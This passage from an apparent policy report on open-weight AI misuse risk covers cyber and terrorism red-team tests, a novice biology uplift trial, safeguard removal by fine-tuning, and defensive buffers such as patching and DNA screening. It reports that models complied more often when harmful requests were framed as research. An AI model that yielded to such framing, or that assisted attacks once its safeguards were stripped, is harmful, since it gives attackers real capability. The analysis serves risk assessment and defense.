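Another way to compare open and closed models is to ask them for help with an attack. Scale AI, a company that tests models for their developers, did this with six models in September 2026. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the 1,849 prompts, which people wrote to cover eight types of attack capability and 20 ways of persuading a model to cooperate. Another language model judged the answers and marked a violation if an answer was offensive in purpose and specific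 enough to act on.

An open-weight model had the highest violation rate, at 44% of the prompts (about 810). Every closed frontier model was below 16%, and the two lowest were below 1%.

The test used the open-weight model as its developer released it. An attacker can remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning, so a modified copy may answer well over 44% of the prompts. The provider of a closed model can also notice someone who sends hundreds of suspicious requests and suspend the account. The real difference in access is therefore probably larger than the difference between the percentages.

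The difference in danger could be smaller, because the test did not check whether the answers would work. A model that answers every request but writes faulty code may help an attacker less than a capable one that answers a few. Willison quotes results from ExploitGym, the benchmark behind the Hugging Face intrusion, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120, while most of the other systems succeeded on fewer than 15. A risk assessment needs to measure both a model's willingness to help and its ability to do so.

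Each prompt in Scale AI's test was also a single message. Real attackers can divide a job into harmless-looking parts or let a model run and correct its own code. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as coding agents. The percentages don't measure how many answers an attacker could have found with a search engine, which is what matters for marginal risk. They also don't measure how often the closed models would have refused a legitimate investigator, as happened at Hugging Face.

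### Do open weights help defenders enough?

VulnCheck concludes that, for now, giving defenders more advanced models is more likely to help them strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. Its data fit that view, since the number of published flaws has grown much faster than the number attackers exploit. But the conclusion is about advanced models in general, including closed ones, and VulnCheck says the balance may change as these models become more widely available.

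Open-weight models give other defenders the same privacy and freedom from refusals that Hugging Face had. Attackers avoid refusals too, and they don't have to persuade anyone to install a patch. A model can find a flaw and draft a patch in an afternoon, but the maintainer still has to check it, and thousands of customers have to install it.

When AI speeds up both attacks and patching, organizations that still patch slowly end up worse off. Suppose attackers normally begin to exploit a certain flaw 60 days after publication, and AI reduces this to 10 days. A bank that installs the patch on day 7 is safe in both cases. A clinic that installs it on day 90 is exposed for 80 days instead of 30. If AI also lets the bank patch on day 3, the clinic is still exposed for 80 days.

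The benefits of open-weight models may go mostly to organizations with good security teams, while those without one bear most of the added risk. Hugging Face had the staff and hardware to run a large model within days of an attack, but few clinics have either. Nobody has measured whether the gains outweigh the losses. The data don't show a large increase in attacks from open-weight releases, but they couldn't show one clearly, because investigators rarely learn which model an attacker used.

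### Organizations that patch too slowly

Websites are a common weak point. In the first half of 2026, a third of the flaws on VulnCheck's list were in content management systems, the software people use to build and update sites. Many of these flaws were in WordPress add-ons. The owner of a small site may not know which add-ons it uses, or that one needs an update.

Many attackers also rely on organizations that have ignored a patch for years. Of the 495 flaws newly known to be exploited, 55 had been public for more than four years. For victims of these older flaws, the problem was probably not that AI had left them less time to patch. Some old devices no longer receive patches, so their owners have to replace them.

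About 100,000 health care providers use OpenEMR, a free medical records system that holds data on more than 200 million patients. In November 2026, VulnCheck and others published more than 100 flaws in it. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attacks on VulnCheck's decoy copies of OpenEMR began within a day of the first large batch. By the end of the month, the decoys had recorded more than 1,000 attacks from only 12 internet addresses, but they can't show how many real clinics the attackers broke into. A clinic that took Verizon's median of 43 days to patch would still have been vulnerable in mid-December. None of the flaws had appeared on CISA's list by December 4.

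Monitor-and-respond already fails for organizations like these because flaws are discovered faster than they can fix them. Better detection of AI misuse would not help a clinic that has no one to install updates. Suppliers could do more by updating their customers' software automatically or running it for them, so that one company's work protects thousands of others. But a faulty automatic update can disrupt every customer at once, and a hospital may reasonably want to test updates before they reach medical equipment.

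## Biological and terrorist attacks

A company can usually rebuild its systems after a cyberattack, but if someone prepares a bombing or a biological attack in private, the first visible harm may be the disaster itself. To prevent it, somebody has to notice the preparations. If the weapon is a contagious pathogen, officials can also limit the harm by finding the outbreak while it is still small.

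### What an attacker does away from the computer

A person who plans an attack with a downloaded model leaves no log with any provider. But he still has to obtain materials, find somewhere to work and often deal with other people. Any of these steps can alert someone, such as a supplier, landlord, relative or informant, whether he used an open-weight model, a closed one or a book.

The most specific check against biological attacks happens when someone orders DNA. Biologists routinely buy custom DNA from manufacturers. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms, and checks who the customer is and why they want the DNA. If something looks wrong, an employee reviews the order before the company makes anything. Screening can therefore stop an attack as well as detect it, possibly months before anyone would be hurt.

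Screening DNA orders protects only as well as the least careful supplier, because an attacker can look for a company that doesn't screen. It also can't catch someone who already has a sample of a pathogen. Most people who order DNA from a dangerous virus are studying it, so most flagged orders will be false alarms, as most alerts about exposed servers would be.

Materials for a conventional attack often have everyday uses, so buying them is weaker evidence of a plot. Police depend more on tips and on the plotters' contacts, and a model can replace some of those contacts. Someone who once had to ask for advice on an extremist forum, where an informant might be reading, can now ask a model running on his own laptop.

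A model may speed up an attacker's research without shortening the physical steps. For example, a plot might need 30 days of research and 30 days of buying and building. If a model cuts the research to 5 days, the plot takes 35 days instead of 60, but police still have 30 days to detect the buying and building. That period shrinks only if the model also helps the attacker make fewer mistakes and purchases.

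*AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that an Al Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. The finding came from Tech Against Terrorism, a London nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online. The attack happened even though ChatGPT's provider could in principle have seen the requests.

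The nonprofit has recorded more than 30 plots and attacks in which someone used AI as an operational assistant, and connects them to more than 70 deaths. Some of these attackers would probably have managed without AI. The count also lags behind events, because many cases become public only through an arrest or a trial.

### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, AI models did very well on written biology tests. METR (2026) noted that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether such a model could help a beginner do the lab work.

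*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one of a kind used in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They ran these closed models without the usual safety classifiers, which makes the trial more relevant to open-weight models, whose users can switch such filters off.

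Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not significant. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%.

The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, a slight handicap, to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

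Modest gains at each stage could compound over a whole project. If a novice has a 20% chance of completing each of three independent stages, the chance of completing all three is 0.8%. If AI raises the chance at each stage to 28%, the overall chance rises to about 2.2%. This kind of compounding didn't appear in the trial, but the trial was too small to rule it out.

The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices may not have known enough to spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because laboratory techniques are easier to copy from a video than from text.

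The trial is already dated because its participants mostly used models released before July 2025, and GPT-5 became available only in the last two weeks. Newer models may make fewer errors, and people have had another year to learn how to use AI models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. A trained biologist may also gain more from a model than a novice, because an expert can recognize wrong answers and ask better questions.

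The trial included Claude Opus 4. When Anthropic released the model in May 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific background to make and use biological weapons. Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?*, concluded that a freely downloadable model with the same abilities would probably follow soon. The trial is somewhat reassuring about what novices can do with models of that generation, but much less so about the models of late 2026.

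Repeating the trial could give the kind of early warning NTIA wanted, because researchers can measure an effect in a laboratory before anyone misuses a model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold effect in a future trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. An effect that large would be well outside the range in the 2025 data.

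### How readily models help with terrorist plans

In a pilot test published in July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, for help with many kinds of terrorist activity, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Almost a third of the responses gave meaningful help, defined as more than a competent person could gather from public sources in a similar time. This comparison makes the test more informative about marginal risk than Scale AI's test of cyberattack prompts, which had no such baseline.

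The testers sent each prompt as a single message and did not argue with refusals, so a persistent user would probably get models to comply more often. Models complied with 17% of requests that openly stated a harmful aim and 42% of the same requests when the testers presented them as research.

The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of requests in a group that included operational security (keeping a plot hidden). This matters for monitor-and-respond because police rely on plotters making mistakes.

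The group repeated the test on more than 130 models in the autumn, and three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, so one that refused 99 such requests and fully answered the hundredth would fail. The result does not mean that the models had become more dangerous since July.

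A good score at release is weak evidence of what people can do with a modified copy of an open-weight model. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 on terrorism-related tests, but only about 3 after someone removed its safeguards, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi*. It is a small model from 2024, so its answers may be of limited use to an attacker. A much stronger model with its safeguards removed would be more worrying. Tech Against Terrorism urges governments to track how such copies circulate. Tracking could show which copies are popular, but not who is planning an attack with them.

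Closed models also help with attack plans. According to *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), the US Government Accountability Office reported on November 18 that its investigators had obtained workable attack plans from four closed models: Claude, Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT. An open-weight model may therefore add little to what a would-be bomber can already get, and its main advantage for him is privacy.

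Neither the trial nor the benchmark measures how often attacks succeed because of AI. The trial tested whether people could do laboratory work, but none of them was an attacker and the researchers supplied the equipment. The benchmark tested what models would write, and no one tried to act on the output.

### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) imagine that an AI-enabled biological, chemical or cyber attack has already happened and ask what went wrong. Their paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, argues that specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions.

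In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Pazzanese (2026) interviewed Casper about the paper. The researchers count an attack as major if its casualties or damage pass roughly the same thresholds as in the California and New York laws. Casper expects such an attack to involve an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

This prediction covers all models except closed ones with good safeguards, so it could come true without showing whether open or closed releases are more dangerous. If investigators could not identify the model, the prediction might also be impossible to check.

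Developers' decisions matter most for open-weight models because a release is permanent, whereas a distributor can delete a model stripped of its safeguards and a government can change its rules. Casper hopes that the work will speed up an informed discussion after a first attack, so that nobody can repeat it. That is a sensible use of monitor-and-respond, though by then the strategy may have failed once.

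The paper's focus on biological, chemical and cyber attacks matches what AI companies and government institutes mostly test for. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should give conventional attacks similar weight. It warns that a major AI-enabled attack could lead to heavy-handed regulation, including restrictions on distributing models. The state reporting laws have a similar gap. They cover only a few listed causes, so a bombing planned with AI advice might not count as a critical incident, however many people it killed.

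### Why skeptics expect less

Many terrorism researchers think the danger of AI-enabled mass-casualty weapons is overstated. Terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable and adaptable methods. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s, but has never demonstrated a serious operational capability. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect of AI will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary," with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

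The physical work is another reason for doubt. Even with perfect instructions, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and someone may notice during the time it takes to get them. The laboratory trial supports this argument, since about 19 in 20 participants failed to complete the core tasks in a fully equipped laboratory. But the trial didn't include buying materials or setting up a laboratory, so it can't show how hard those steps are. Adler acknowledged that materials might limit attackers more than expected, though Anthropic had tested whether its model could help with acquiring them.

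The skeptics are probably right that most terrorists will keep using familiar weapons, but they may also use open-weight models, which can be cheap, easy to use and adaptable too. Former members of Boko Haram told Juelich that they began using AI years ago, and the group has used it in combat and daily operations. The terrorism scholars Broekaret and Clarke reject the most alarming predictions, but think tools that make planning easier are especially useful to al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, because both are decentralized and inspire followers to act alone.

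If AI mainly makes familiar attacks easier to plan, police can keep using their existing methods but may have more plots to investigate. Suppose they normally face 20 serious plots a year and stop 18. If the number of plots rose to 30 and they still stopped 90%, three attacks would succeed instead of two. But 12 would succeed if police had the staff to stop only 18, so response capacity would matter more in this case than any new weapon.

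The history of failed attempts at biological weapons is reassuring, but it would give little warning if groups became more capable. One group that overcame the bottlenecks could do more harm than all the failed attempts before it. The skeptics' argument that the physical steps are difficult therefore supports monitoring those steps, but not relying on their difficulty for protection.

### Catching an outbreak early

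If an attacker releases a contagious pathogen, a doctor may be the first to notice. But a new disease that begins with fever and a cough could spread for weeks before anyone realizes it is unusual.

Sewage testing can detect a virus sooner than doctors can, because many infected people shed it before they seek care or without ever feeling ill. In 2022, health officials in London found poliovirus in sewage, although no cases of paralysis had been reported, and offered young children an extra dose of vaccine.

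The usual laboratory test, PCR, detects only genetic sequences the laboratory has chosen to look for. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it could also find an unknown or engineered virus. But viruses that infect people make up a tiny share of that material. A laboratory has to read an enormous number of fragments to find them, which costs more and may delay detection until more people are infected.

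Estimates of how many people must be infected before sewage testing detects an outbreak vary widely. Hart and Halden calculated in 2020 that testing sewage for the COVID-19 virus could, in theory, detect one infected person among 100 to 2,000,000 others, depending on local conditions such as the temperature and how long the sewage took to reach the sampling point. In a city of 10 million people, between 5 and 100,000 could be infected at detection.

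The table applies both ends of this range, and a value in between, to an outbreak that starts with 10 people. It assumes that the number infected doubles every four days, which is within the range for early COVID-19, and that the laboratory needs a week to collect a sample, analyze it and confirm the result.

| Detection threshold | Infected when the virus becomes detectable | Days since the start | Infected a week later, at the alarm |
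|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000,000 | 10 (already above the threshold of 5) | 0 | 34 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 27 | 3,400 |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 53 | 336,000 |

A test 10 times as sensitive would detect the virus about 13 days sooner, and getting results in two days instead of seven would save five days. Metagenomic sequencing would probably be toward the less sensitive end of the table, although that would depend on the virus and on how much the city spent.

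A new vaccine would come too late to stop the early spread. The first COVID-19 vaccines to complete full trials were authorized nearly 11 months after the virus's genome was published. An international effort aims to cut this to 100 days, but in the middle row of the table, 3,400 cases would grow to millions within seven weeks if nothing slowed the virus.

Responders therefore need measures they can use on the day of the alarm, such as isolating patients, limiting gatherings and handing out respirators (filtering masks). If these stretched the doubling time from 4 days to 16, the 3,400 infections would grow to about 260,000 over the next 100 days. That would be a serious epidemic, but 97% of the city would still be uninfected when the vaccine arrived. With the least sensitive test, the same measures would fail, because 336,000 infections would spread through most of the city before the vaccine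 arrived.

Respirators help on the first day only if somebody bought them beforehand and knows how to distribute them. Hospital staff and the people who keep water, power and food supplies running would need them first, because losing those services could kill people who were never infected.

Early detection works the same way whether an outbreak began with an attack, a laboratory accident or an animal, so a government can justify paying for it even if the skeptics are right about AI. It does nothing against a bomb, and sewage monitoring would help little against a poison or a disease that doesn't spread between people. Because the attacker chooses the weapon, a city well prepared for a contagious virus might still have no warning of a different kind of attack.

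## Using the time before open models catch up

Respirators, DNA screening and automatic software updates help only if they are in place before an attack. Officials can learn what to prepare for before misuse occurs, because dangerous capabilities have usually appeared first in closed models. If a closed model can break into a company's network this spring, people will probably be able to download one that can do the same some months later. NTIA hoped to use this interval.

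### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards.

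Toner doubts that this could work for more than a couple of years. Each year's best model costs more to train than the last, but the cost of matching an existing model falls quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. A government that wants to deny terrorists a fixed capability, such as help with attacking a power grid, therefore has to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch everyone with a large plot of land.

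She still supports restrictions that delay the spread of a capability, as long as society uses the delay to prepare. Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to organize the preparations by dividing the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, the use succeeds, and the damage follows. Restrictions on models act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the other three without restricting the models.

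In the hypothetical phishing campaign, an electricity company could make misuse harder by keeping its employees' names and contact details off the web. It could make the emails less likely to succeed by training staff and limiting who can reach sensitive systems. It could reduce the damage from a successful break-in with backup equipment and a repair plan. None of this requires anyone to know which model wrote the emails. The company could do all of it before the criminal started, so the 33-day delay in recognizing the campaign would matter much less.

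### How long the buffer lasts

Most estimates now put open-weight models four to eight months behind closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* cites a now outdated 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

The most recent estimate of this lag is for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model on the group's index of hacking ability, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

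The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier model, GLM-5.2, which came out in June. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 separate hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2.

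The US government's testing center, CAISI, covers more subjects. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April, was about eight months behind in general ability (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was comparable to a closed model from December 2025 in general ability and to one from February 2026 in hacking. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index for January to May 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a simpler calculation and found a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2.

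| Source | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months on separate tasks, almost 7 on long attacks |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 3.4 months |
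| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available each day | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's later figures for hacking show a shorter lag than the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, but Epoch AI's general figure rose slightly, from three months to four.

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tests matters most. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind instead of eight. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw any results, and included private ones that no developer could have trained on. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers focus more on the public ones.

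Some tests are also too easy to show a gap. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and the closed Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. But on a private test of translating software between programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

The estimated lag also depends on the statistical method. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one is significantly better, which gives a lag of four months. If the open-weight model had to score higher, the lag would be six months. *How far behind are open models?* points out a bias that would make the lag look longer than it is. The first model to pass a given score is often partly lucky, and closed models get more chances to be lucky because testers usually run more of them.

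A lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task:

chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

On the scale that CAISI publishes, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, a closed model from the same month, scored 1,260. If DeepSeek's model would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. When the most capable models improve this suddenly, open-weight models may need longer than usual to catch up. AISI observed a similar jump in hacking ability in April 2026, with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and says it cannot predict from its measurements when open-weight models will reach the same level.

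All of these lags are measured from when a closed model becomes available for testing. Companies sometimes hold back their best models, so the real lag may be longer. That extra time helps defenders only if the company tells them what the model can do.

None of the estimates measures help with biological weapons, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities. How long open models will take to catch up in biology is therefore largely unknown.

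### When ordinary hardware is enough

The first open-weight models with a new capability tend to be too large for a home computer. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 160 gigabytes, several times the memory of a gaming graphics card. Most people who want to use the model have to rent computers, and the hosting company may notice misuse.

That opportunity doesn't last long either. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. If that still holds and the best open-weight models are four to eight months behind the frontier, hosting companies have at most another four to eight months before offenders can run equally capable models at home. Epoch AI measured general performance, so the time could be quite different for a particular kind of misuse.

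Repeated attempts are also getting cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one full run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with $1,000 could afford about 12 runs with Opus, 22 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't get as far into the network, but an attacker who tries 840 weakly defended targets may need only a few successes.

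### A patch and a vaccine

Whether a buffer of four to eight months is long enough depends on the defense. The median time to fix an exploited flaw is 43 days, while the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine took nearly 11 months (see table).

| Defense | Time needed | With a 4-month buffer (120 days) | With an 8-month buffer (240 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a software patch | 43 days | 77 days to spare | 197 days to spare |
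| Developing a vaccine | About 330 days | 210 days too late | 90 days too late |

The median of 43 days to install a patch fits easily within even the shorter buffer, but those days begin only once a patch exists. If defenders first needed 60 days to find the flaw and write the patch, 17 days of that buffer would remain. Many organizations also take much longer than the median.

Patching becomes riskier once open models catch up, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw is. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Software makers therefore have good reason to fix as many flaws as they can before an open-weight model reaches this level.

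The vaccine comes too late in both cases, and even so the vaccine row is too optimistic, because nobody can develop a vaccine against an engineered virus before knowing what the virus is. The 100-day goal for new vaccines would fit into either buffer, but the 100 days would also start only after the outbreak.

During the buffer, a government can prepare for many possible pathogens at once. Toner suggests stockpiles of protective equipment, wider disease monitoring, vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, and factories that can quickly switch to a new product. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) similarly argue in *The Next Mythos Moments* that a few weeks' lead might have been enough for software companies to deal with Mythos, but biological defenses take so long to build that governments have to start before a dangerous model exists.

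When Toner wrote, OpenAI had said that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known pathogens, and she thought the buffer for that capability had already begun. The laboratory trial with 153 novices later found no significant benefit from AI, so the buffer may have begun later than she thought. Starting on the defenses too early is still a smaller mistake than starting too late, because they take so long to put in place.

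### Early access for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos to a small group of organizations before anyone else, through Project Glasswing. The partners included Apple, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, whose software many other products depend on. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) explains that such partners can find and fix flaws in their own code before attackers get a similar model. When a partner fixes a flaw, everyone who uses its software can benefit. OpenAI has a broader program, which gives qualifying defenders different levels of access to its GPT-5.4-Cyber model.

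The head start from Mythos was probably at least three months. In July the British and American testers examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the company was due to publish the model's weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading closed models. Kimi K3 also never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the leading closed models did so in 20 of 41 cases on average.

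Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts, so a model well behind the frontier can still attack a small, badly defended network by itself. Eight months have passed since April, longer than any recent estimate of the hacking lag. Defenders who haven't used that time shouldn't count on having much more.

### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Developers of open-weight models can give defenders more time by releasing models in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company announced the model on August 14 and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason for such a delay before.

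The two weeks between the announcement and the release lengthen open models' lag of four to seven months by only about 7 to 12%, and are a third of the median time for patching. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 flaws it had found in 269 open-source projects. If the maintainers had first heard of these flaws on the day of the announcement, they would have had to fix 174 a day to finish before the release.

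The delay is more useful as a precedent, because it shows that a company can postpone an open release for safety reasons and still go through with it. If developers agreed to base such delays on how long the most important fixes take, the next one could be longer.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can also try to keep a particular dangerous ability out of an open-weight model while its general abilities catch up. The most promising method is to remove hazardous material, such as papers on making viruses more dangerous, from the training data. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted later attempts to add the knowledge far better than models whose developers had tried to remove it after training. The filtering didn't make the models worse at unrelated tasks. Researchers have undone leading methods for removing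 knowledge after training by fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

Filtering training data doesn't help if the user supplies the missing information, for example by giving the model a folder of scientific papers. Researchers also don't know in detail which training material leads to which abilities.

Filtering training data probably suits biology better than hacking, because a model that is good at writing software will also be fairly good at finding its flaws. Z.AI says on its page for *GLM-5.3* that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from later training. Filtering the base model's data more strictly might therefore have done little to prevent GLM-5.3's gains in hacking.

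### Thresholds that depend on resilience

The framework that Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI ties the decision to release a model to the state of society's defenses. Under it, developers judge where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what they could get it to do after modifying it, and how well society could withstand the harm. A release crosses the threshold when the first three factors together imply more harm than society could withstand. A model that is too dangerous to release this year could therefore become acceptable next year if defenses improve.

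If a model could help someone design a dangerous DNA sequence and most DNA manufacturers still accept orders without checking them, the developer should wait or release the model only to vetted users. Once nearly all manufacturers screen their orders, publishing the weights might be acceptable. This gives developers who want to publish their weights a reason to support better defenses.

The rule is hard to apply, though. The framework recommends an overall judgment and gives no numbers, and the developer making that judgment usually wants to release the model. The framework also refers to the resilience of the society that receives the model, but people in every country can download it. A model that is safe enough for a country with strong hospitals and strict DNA screening might not be safe enough for one with weaker defenses. A cautious developer would have to use the weaker country as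 its standard, which could delay releases for years.

### When no warning comes

The buffer disappears if an open-weight model is the first to gain a dangerous capability. FutureSearch found that no open-weight model had ever held first place alone on the main general indices, though some had led on narrower tests. For example, Z.AI reports that GLM-5.3 leads on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, even though Epoch AI puts the model's overall hacking ability six to seven months behind. Attackers may need only one strong skill, so defenders should track separate skills as well as overall scores.

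Under the framework, a release that exceeds the closed frontier needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. Kimi K3's testers had 11 days between the model's launch and the planned release of its weights. That was enough for a preliminary assessment, but an organization could have done little with the results in the days that remained.

A dangerous capability can also exist for months before anyone notices it. Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, and the model's ability still grew faster than the company expected. Toner also worries that someone could invent a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

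To keep capabilities from going unnoticed, she mainly proposes better forecasting, since an earlier warning lengthens the buffer as much as a later release does. Laboratory trials with novices can help, but only if companies share the results. Leicht and Phillips-Robins fear that executives who discovered dangerous biological abilities in their next model might hesitate to tell the government if no rule required it. They want CAISI to expand and to develop tests for open-weight models now, since nobody can prepare such tests at the last minute.

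### Who gets the head start

Early access favors large companies. The first Glasswing partners were mostly big American firms, while hospitals, water utilities and ports had to wait. Ee and Kraprayoon accept that restricted access divides defenders into those with access and those without, delays useful products and makes it harder for outsiders to check what a company says about its model.

Early access would start with companies that already protect many others, such as cloud providers and firms that manage security for their customers. A small utility could then benefit from a new model without running it. Access should also extend to defenders in allied countries. These steps would make early access less unfair, but some unfairness would remain because somebody still has to choose who gets it first.

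A time limit is another partial answer, because a competitor shut out for two weeks loses much less than one shut out indefinitely. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's two-week restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using the most capable hacking models and have set no end date.

Supporters of open-weight models think broad access is the best defense. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, as reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A critic quoted in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The disagreement is partly about timing, because a later open release gives attackers less of an advantage if hospitals get several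 months to prepare.

### Time gained but not used

Defenders may waste the time before open models catch up. Ee and Kraprayoon compare this period to China's COVID-19 lockdowns, which kept the virus out for about two years. Too few elderly people got vaccinated in that time, and the vaccines were weaker than the best available elsewhere. As a result, many people died when the restrictions ended.

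There are signs of the same problem with AI. In June 2026 the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI models could dramatically worsen cyber threats within months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations. Anthropic's public ledger also shows a backlog of unfixed flaws, because early access has helped defenders find flaws much faster than they can fix them.

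Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments, besides arranging access, to set up a program modeled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop COVID-19 vaccines quickly. Officials would first decide which services matter most, such as water and electricity. Developers and security companies would then turn the models into tools for those services and test them on simulated copies of real systems, where mistakes do no harm. Finally, engineers would help the organizations install the tools on site.

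Parts of this already exist. A US health research agency is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment, and one of its teams is building a simulated hospital for testing. That is a small sum for all the country's hospitals, and no similar program appears to cover water utilities or ports.

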